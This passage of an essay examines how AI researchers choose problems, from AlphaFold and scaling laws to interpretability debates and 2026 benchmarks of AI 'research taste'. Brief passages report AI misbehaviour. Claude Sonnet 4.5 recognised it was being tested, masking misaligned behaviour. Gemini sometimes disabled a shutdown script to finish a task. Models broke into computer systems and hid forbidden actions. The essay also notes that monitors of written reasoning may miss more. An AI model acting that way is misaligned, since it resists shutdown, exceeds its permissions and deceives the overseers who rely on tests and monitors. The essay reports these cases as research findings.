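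Some of the stayers' success was foreseeable. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every two years, which amounts to a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Someone who noticed in 1995 that neural networks improved with more data and computing had good reason to expect them to keep improving. But nobody could have known that the games industry would produce a chip well suited to them, or that Li would risk her career on a dataset.

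It is also hard to judge the stayers without knowing about people who stayed loyal to other unpopular methods. Suppose there were ten such methods in 1995, each with an independent 10% chance of succeeding within twenty years. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%, and its supporters would look farsighted even if everyone had chosen their method at random.

The researchers who left neural networks may not have chosen badly either. Krizhevsky released his code, and within a few years most of the field had taken up neural networks. A scientist who had spent the intervening years publishing on support vector machines could switch too. The field benefited because a few people kept working on the old approach, as in Kitcher's example of the chemists, but it did not need everyone to do so.

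### Protein structure at DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, heard about protein structure from a fellow student at Cambridge in the 1990s and kept it in mind for about twenty years. In lectures he has given three conditions for a problem that suits AI. It should involve searching an enormous number of combinations, have a clear measure of success to optimise, and come with plenty of data or an accurate simulator that can generate it. Go met all three. DeepMind began serious work on proteins in 2016, soon after its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

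A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. By one common estimate, a typical protein could in principle fold in 10³⁰⁰ ways. DeepMind could measure its success with CASP, a contest that structural biologists had run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids predicted close to their correct positions.

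The data came from Perutz's successors, who had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank by 2020. At Hill and Stein's figure of roughly $120,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $20 billion, and no AI company would have spent that much to find out whether the idea worked.

These structures alone did not give researchers a way to attack the problem. They also needed the sequences of related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together tend to lie close to each other. Cheap DNA sequencing had supplied millions of sequences to compare, and by 2016 academic groups were already using neural networks to predict which pairs touch.

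DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, but its typical score on the hardest proteins was below 60. The team decided that the design could not be improved much further and largely rebuilt it. In 2020 the new version scored a median of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins, where the best entries had scored around 40 for much of the previous decade. The contest's organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

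DeepMind solved a carefully defined part of the protein-folding problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, a question that helped make the problem famous. As with Brenner's worm, the narrower question was the one people could answer, and in this case the answer was very useful by itself.

The size of DeepMind's contribution is less clear than the scores suggest. By July 2021 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. RoseTTAFold was not an independent discovery, because Baker's group had learned the outline of DeepMind's method from its presentation at CASP. Still, the data and the main clue were available to everyone, and other groups were improving quickly. DeepMind may have brought the solution forward by a few years.

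Hassabis's conditions also measure tractability far more than importance. Chess problems meet them as well as protein problems do. The conditions favour problems with plenty of data, as do the AI tools that natural scientists have adopted.

### Language models and scaling at OpenAI

OpenAI's bet on language models depended on a measurement. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss L falls smoothly as the amount of computation C grows, roughly as

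L ∝ C^−0.05,

provided that the model and its training data are large enough. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving it takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as much.

Loss falls slowly but unusually predictably as models are scaled up. A company can train several small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the predicted line. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

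Few research problems come with such a reliable estimate of tractability. However, the line predicts only how well the model will predict text, which nobody needed for its own sake. OpenAI was betting that lower loss would bring useful abilities, and these were much harder to forecast. In OpenAI's tests, the second-largest version of GPT-3 added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. The largest version was almost always correct, but the size at which this would happen could not be read from the smooth line.

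The approach behind GPT-3 was already public. Researchers at Google had published the Transformer, the network design it used, in 2017, and that same year a team at Baidu showed that errors fall predictably with more data in several areas of machine learning. Google also had more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI therefore seems to have differed from its rivals mainly in how valuable it thought a lower loss would be, and in how much of its budget it was willing to bet on that judgment.

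Many critics thought that building ever larger language models was the wrong problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 that summer and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. In one test, they gave it a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person then died. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues also objected to the energy the models consumed and the prejudices they absorbed from the internet. They worried that large models were drawing researchers away from work on real language understanding.

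The forecasts about ability have held up poorly. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and people who gave up on the approach because of failures like the grape juice example missed a great deal. The objections about energy, prejudice and crowding are about whether the work's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so the models' success does not refute them.

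Even with a measured trend to guide them, researchers misjudged how to use extra computation. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on larger models. For ten times the computation, their figures implied a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. Using the same computation as DeepMind's largest model, they trained a model a quarter of its size on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model performed better. Several laboratories had therefore been building models that were too large for their data for about two years.

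### Interpretability and the hope of a full explanation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out why a trained network behaves as it does, which is not obvious from inspecting its weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this aim by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain harmful behaviour in current models and perhaps help people anticipate it in future ones.

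In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the goal of interpretability research was the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He said this goal had often felt very distant, but several breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track. According to Robert Wiblin, the field had also grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

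Much of the optimism came from the *sparse autoencoder*. Early work had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one in an image network that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each item would have a single meaning.

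### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped aiming for a complete explanation of how neural networks work. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activity of the network it was trained on. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but it was out of reach. They could reduce the error, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would let them do.

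The team learned more from what they call *proxy tasks*, which are tests on present models that stand in for a more distant goal. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a sparse autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but the team decided this did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

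Their main example of a better choice came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the signal by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

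Google DeepMind's team tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini was solving mathematics problems when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was putting the mathematics ahead of the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings.

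The team calls full explanation "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to abandon it, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with practical tasks. New models also made more of these tasks available, since earlier ones did not show behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested. In open-ended exploration, the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

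In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Polanyi had made a similar argument about Einstein. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did because they enjoy it. Neither side gave figures for how often each approach succeeds.

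### The case for the older aim

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding models. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different.

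Gao disputes the claim that the ambitious aim lacks good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation by removing everything it leaves out and checking whether the model still works. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 in all. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. As he partly concedes, the comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier study explained an existing one. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is hard to match. This is Weitzman's reasoning about long shots, which works best if other people are pursuing safer options.

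A commenter replied that no person could hold a full explanation of a model in mind, because a model absorbs so much detail from the world. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He notes that biologists do not seem daunted by living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them. But even a complete map of the nervous system of Brenner's worm did not explain how the worm behaves.

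In autumn 2026 new evidence suggested that the older aim was more tractable than people had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its most famous examples of superposition, including one he had helped to discover. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of one language model's neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a newer model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if strong positive and negative activity count separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He called this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

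Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If this holds up, a shared belief led many researchers to spend years building tools to separate concepts that were mostly separate already.

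Researchers who can interpret a network's neurons are still far from being able to interpret the whole network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look important on inspection but do nothing useful, or even do harm, when the model runs. Such connections can mislead even someone who understands every component perfectly. The model had only one layer, which suggests how much work remains before anyone can read a large model like a program.

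Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their work at Anthropic, the company's interpretability team explained why it too had moved away from trying to explain models fully. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text have improved well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

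The other reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

This choice can still be reasonable when there is better evidence for the old aim. Suppose that a full explanation would be worth 50 units and has a 20% chance of success after five years' work, while a monitoring tool would be worth 10 units and has a 60% chance after eighteen months. The explanation then has an expected value of 2 units per year of work, and the tool has 4. If the new findings doubled the explanation's chance of success to 40%, the two would be equal. But if the most dangerous models arrive in three years, the explanation will come too late to help with them. Someone who expects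 more time, or who thinks that practical tools will fail on very capable models, can accept the same evidence and reasonably choose the older aim.

### Defining the problem

Shunyu Yao argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that the whole field should change how it chooses problems. For decades, AI researchers had mainly invented new training methods and shown that these did better on existing tests. By 2025, he wrote, one general recipe for reinforcement learning had begun to work across many kinds of task, from software engineering to competition mathematics. A method designed for one task might improve performance on it by 5%, while the next general model might improve it by 30% without being aimed at that task. Yao concluded that deciding what AI should do, and how to measure its success, now matters more than solving problems that others have set.

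He pointed out that AI had beaten world champions and passed difficult exams without much effect on the economy. He blamed tests that differ from real work. For example, most tests let a system finish a task without talking to anyone, while a real assistant has to deal with people throughout. Most also treat every task as separate, though an engineer gets better at working on a program as she gets to know it.

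Researchers had little reason to design better tests. Yao noted that the paper introducing the Transformer had over 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest used as the Transformer's main test had about 1,300. Such unequal credit may leave too few people working on defining problems.

The earlier choices support part of his argument. Researchers used Li's dataset to show that a neglected method worked, and Google DeepMind's team lost time on sparse autoencoders because it had chosen a poor measure. But both cases date from before 2025, so defining problems well was valuable long before the general recipe existed. Even a well-defined problem can take a long time to solve. CASP had posed a clear problem with a fair test for 26 years before AlphaFold came close to solving it.

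The same companies also pursued clear, ambitious goals that led to much less. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which let AI systems practise on more than a thousand games and other programs using a screen, keyboard and mouse. It soon moved on to other work. In 2019 its robotics team taught a mechanical hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, a goal as concrete as Schulman's running robot, but by 2021 OpenAI had closed the team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, blamed a shortage of data. People who retell the company's history usually dwell on GPT-3. Judging how well OpenAI or DeepMind chooses problems would require a list of everything they tried and what each attempt cost, and neither has published one.

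## Whether AI systems can choose problems

Researchers who test AI models can record every choice the models make, including the bad ones, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or DeepMind has a full list of what those companies tried. Several groups did this in 2026 and said they were measuring research taste, but they did not all measure the same skill. Perutz chose a problem when he picked haemoglobin, and he chose an experiment on that problem when he decided to attach mercury atoms to it. If he guessed beforehand whether the mercury would reveal the phases, he was predicting a result. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. So far AI systems have done best at choosing experiments and worst at choosing problems, where the tests are also least reliable.

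### Predicting results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave an AI system descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked it which would score better on a set of tests. The pairs came from conference papers, which also supplied the answers. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs and a tool for finding relevant papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the extra training, leading models at the time did no better than guessing.

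The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, which luck could plausibly explain. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than anyone would spend choosing a project.

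Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so one was often the method the paper proposed and the other a method it was meant to beat. A system could score well by recognising the proposed method. Wen and colleagues found little sign that their system relied on clues such as an idea's age or length. On 35 ideas that other researchers had tested but never published, its accuracy was 63.6%. This lower figure is probably the better guide to how much the system would help someone with new ideas.

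If ratings and results both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the share of pairs that a judge ranks correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 63.6% then implies an r of about 0.41, and 77% implies 0.75. In the earlier arithmetic, choosing a problem one standard deviation better was worth as much as working twice as fast when r was about 0.46. But that r measured how well ratings predict a problem's value, while this one measures how well they predict a method's test score, which can be excellent even if nobody needs the test.

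Prediction may also come to require little compute. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. But they left out pairs with similar scores, and researchers often have to choose between ideas that look about equally good.

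Human reviewers have had trouble predicting how AI-written ideas will turn out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto first found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. For a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either people or the model, then asked reviewers to score the finished projects. Scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas after the ideas were carried out. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, says the AI ideas' initial advantage disappeared, while Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, say it narrowed. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. The result is still a reason to distrust tests of research taste that only ask people whether an idea sounds good.

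### Choosing experiments

In October 2026, P-Zero Research published *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the evaluation that had already influenced the AI Futures Project's estimates of taste. It has eight machine-learning tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and predicting people's preferences. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so the test separates choosing experiments from programming them. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip.

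Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

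The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the results varied enormously between them. But the standard was demanding, since it compared the model's average over several attempts with the best human attempt on each task. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the best models choose experiments more efficiently than experts when the goal is clear and each result comes with a reliable score.

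Much research lacks such a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and nobody measured how much hiding the method would have affected human experts. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

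An AI system also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None had a component new to the literature, but no human submission did either. The experts and the models both succeeded by combining and adjusting known methods.

Part of the skill lies in knowing which experiments are unnecessary, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that each score will equal the last one and the highest accuracy that random variation between runs allows.

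Kanke gave the models more freedom. Six of them read seven recent papers on language technology and, once alone and once as a team, proposed five small experiments for each paper. They estimated each experiment's chance of passing a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other AI systems then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

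The auditors and two other AI judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but the models' rankings gave little help in finding them. A model's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of judgement, because the experiment that the model had written down first was the auditors' favourite about 35% of the time. The first choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

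The forecasts did better. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, while always forecasting the typical pass rate would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that was given only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments did about as well as the one that had read the code and searched the literature.

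This may understate what the models can do, because they knew all five experiments would run and had little reason to rank them carefully. It may also overstate the quality of the experiments, because every label came from an AI model and the auditors judged value after seeing the results. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all started with the same check, both alone and in teams. Tang and Yang found similar crowding among AI-written ideas.

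*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reported a similar result from testing whether 14 models could pick the better way forward at forks in long pieces of work. On research forks, the models were right about 51% of the time, which is close to chance if each fork had two branches.

Some individual cases look more impressive. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google's AI system Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. But if two of the five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone. The account also comes from the company that built the system, and companies are more likely to publicise their successes. Nor does the case show that Co-Scientist can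 choose problems, because Peltz had already chosen this one.

### Choosing problems

No one has yet let AI systems choose research problems freely and then assessed how valuable the answers proved to be. Researchers have instead compared AI systems' judgements and proposals with those of people.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 77% for Anthropic's researchers. With only 92 pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

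The human figure overstates how often researchers agree, though. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they were strongly confident in, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores. A reader commenting on *TASTE* pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. The respondent agreed, but argued that letting a model reason for longer is a fairer way to give it more time. The test therefore shows that models often disagree with researchers on questions where researchers have a settled opinion.

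One test in political science separates questions from methods. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics, each with an important causal question and a design that could answer it. They named the test SnyderBench after Hall's advisor, the political economist Jim Snyder. The models saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which.

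GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat his more than half the time. Graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than his. Part of the success on design may come from progress in the field, since many of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models could draw on better methods developed since. The comparison of questions put the models at a disadvantage, because it compared every usable proposal with the most successful papers of his long career.

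The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, which is compatible with their overall preference for Snyder's. Suppose each grader picks Snyder's question 65% of the time, independently of the others. His questions will win clearly on average, but two graders will agree on only about 55% of the pairs (0.65² + 0.35²). A model could then learn little from one grader's verdict on one question. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a political question partly because a person asked it. This seems unlikely to explain their result, since the graders did not know who had asked.

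Zhong and colleagues gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared the proposals with papers from the first eight months of 2026. An AI judge checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer kinds of match counted for more. The 2026 papers scored about 12% when compared with one another. The AI proposals scored roughly 2% when compared with those papers, or 18% of the human level.

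The comparison favors people, because those writing papers in 2026 could read one another's early drafts and the models could not. None of the six models was among the strongest available, either. Generating many more proposals helped little.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness was turning a direction into a concrete approach, not finding one. Their evidence that the models can find directions is weaker than this suggests. In the area of automated research, human papers covered 200 distinct tasks. One model covered 192 when its agents had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, but only 36 when the agents chose freely. The experimenters had therefore supplied much of the breadth.

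Eleven experts also reviewed 192 papers and proposals without being told which were human-written. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was widest on expected success, at 50 against 71. But authors seldom publish an idea until it has worked, so the papers had already been selected for success. The reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of the AI proposals and may have marked them down for it.

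### Taste or conformity

An AI system that can predict what a field will publish doesn't necessarily know what the field should study. A model judged against the computer vision papers of 2008 would have scored lower for suggesting Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet dataset, since nearly everyone else was working on algorithms. A model that matched human biologists perfectly would keep proposing studies of the same few well-known genes, and it would add little because somebody was going to do that work anyway.

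The results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that matching human ideas is different from proposing good ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest, 46.9, although its proposals were among the least likely to match. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using matches as a measure of taste.

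Reviewers put the expected success of proposals that matched no human paper at 47, compared with 54 for matched ones, and Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker. But the overall ratings differed by only about one point, and the unmatched proposals could be good ideas that people had overlooked. Reviewers share many of their community's beliefs about what works, and evaluators in the medical grant experiment also gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Someone would have to carry out a sample of the unmatched proposals to find out whether they are weaker.

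*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures a paper's value by how quickly it gains citations, on the grounds that a very useful result speeds up the work of many other researchers. Citation speed is closer to importance than a match is, but papers on crowded topics also gain citations quickly, whatever they contribute. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided human opinion altogether by scoring what the experiments achieved, which they could do because they had chosen the problems themselves. Every measure of problem choice so far depends in some way on what people already think.

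### What laboratories delegate

AI companies have delegated a great deal of research to their models, but there is little sign that they have delegated the choice of problems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day.

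As Kanke reports, METR examined the agents at work inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company left its research agenda or budget to them. The two findings are compatible, since a model can lead a project that a person chose. They also cover different periods. METR's assessment covered February and March 2026, when Claude was leading very little of Anthropic's research, so it cannot show whether companies have handed over more of the agenda since.

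Academic scientists divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model to propose something to investigate when they were exploring a direction, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or assess it. AI therefore has some influence on which problems scientists consider, though a person still makes the final choice.

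### When attempts are cheap

If AI can do research quickly and cheaply, progress could depend mainly on choosing problems well. Choosing could also become unnecessary, because researchers could try everything.

People who expect choice to matter more can point to a Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech survey of 637 American and British researchers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI saved these researchers nearly seven hours a week. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) adds that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% felt their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research.

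The backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them. Better choices would help only if some hypotheses are better than others and somebody can tell which, and the backlog isn't evidence of either. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

Good judgement becomes more valuable as the list of ideas grows. In the earlier example, picking the highest-rated of ten ideas multiplied expected value by 1.9 for a weak judge (r = 0.3) and 3.6 for a good one (r = 0.7). With 1,000 ideas, the weak judge's multiplier doubles to about 3.9, while the good judge's grows fivefold to about 19. Both would gain less if the AI's ideas were mostly variations on a few themes.

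*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* makes a more pessimistic calculation. If reading the literature and forming a hypothesis take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. As with faster coding, this limit applies to the time saved but not to the gain from a better hypothesis.

The case for trying everything is strongest in mathematics. In OpenAI's October run on about 4,000 open problems, DeBardeleben reports, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. He also describes a public table that lists the largest known network of each of 126 kinds. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, people replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the entries. AI may not be responsible for all of this, but its involvement is plausible when a computer can both generate a candidate and check it. In Kanke's study, proposing and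 running an experiment cost only about $3 on average when a model worked alone. At that price, it makes sense to run all five without ranking them first.

But an expert's time costs $119 an hour at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, so an hour spent checking a result costs about 40 times as much as the $3 experiment. Whether to try everything depends heavily on the cost of checking.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI-written ideas. Twenty are good and worth $10,000 each once confirmed, and the rest are worth nothing. Each test costs $10 to run, plus the cost of checking the result. The laboratory can test all 1,000 ideas or have a model screen them first. A loose screen keeps 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, which leaves 212 to test. A strict screen based on the same ratings keeps 35% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones, which leaves about 27. The table shows what the laboratory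 gains after paying for the tests.

| Cost of checking one result | Test all 1,000 | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $190,000 | $158,000 | $70,000 |
| $90 | $100,000 | $139,000 | $67,000 |
| $990 | −$800,000 | −$52,000 | $43,000 |

Testing every idea is best when a check costs less than about $40. The loose screen is best between about $40 and $480, and the strict screen is best above $480. When checks are free, screening does harm because it discards good ideas. Judgement makes the difference between profit and loss at $990 a check, because testing 27 ideas picked at random would lose about $22,000.

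Mathematicians whose proofs a computer can verify are close to the top row. A biologist who must grow cells for weeks is in the bottom row or below it. Google DeepMind expects laboratory work to keep determining how fast much of science moves. Many scientists are somewhere in between. In the survey Gamble describes, 88% of scientists spent more than a tenth of the time they saved with AI on checking its output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter.

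Large projects can use both approaches. DeBardeleben suggests searching broadly on a computer, where mistakes waste few resources, and demanding a much stronger case before giving an idea time on a telescope or particle accelerator. He also warns against ranking ideas only one at a time, since the top ideas may all rest on the same assumption. If 30 experiments all depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, there is at least a 50% chance that all 30 will fail.

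Even when checking is free, a computer can confirm only that a proof is correct, not that the theorem matters. Trying every problem removes the need to predict which ones are tractable, and lets people wait to judge importance until they know which ones the AI has solved. OpenAI's run left 372 groups of results to assess instead of 4,000 problems. If a specialist needs two days to understand each group, that is still about three years of work. Somebody also had to choose the problems on the list.

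### The pull of what is easy to measure

Researchers have a reason to choose problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and then treat everything else as unimportant. They cite Hao and colleagues, who found that research topics narrowed where scientists adopted AI.

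One example is the search for a solid material to carry charge in batteries. AI programs can propose materials with almost any property a chemist specifies, but they don't decide whether the next battery most needs a material that conducts better, stays stable where it touches the electrodes, or is easy to manufacture. Conductivity is comparatively easy to calculate, so a laboratory with a powerful program is likely to work on conductivity.

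Suppose estimating one material's conductivity by computer costs $10, while making a material and testing whether a factory could produce it costs $10,000. With $100,000, the laboratory can screen 10,000 materials or make ten. Screening will produce more results and probably more papers, but the ten slow tests are the better choice if manufacturing is keeping these batteries off the market.

Gamble reports that about half the scientists in the Google survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said their research agendas had become broader and more ambitious. The survey did not track what those projects achieved.
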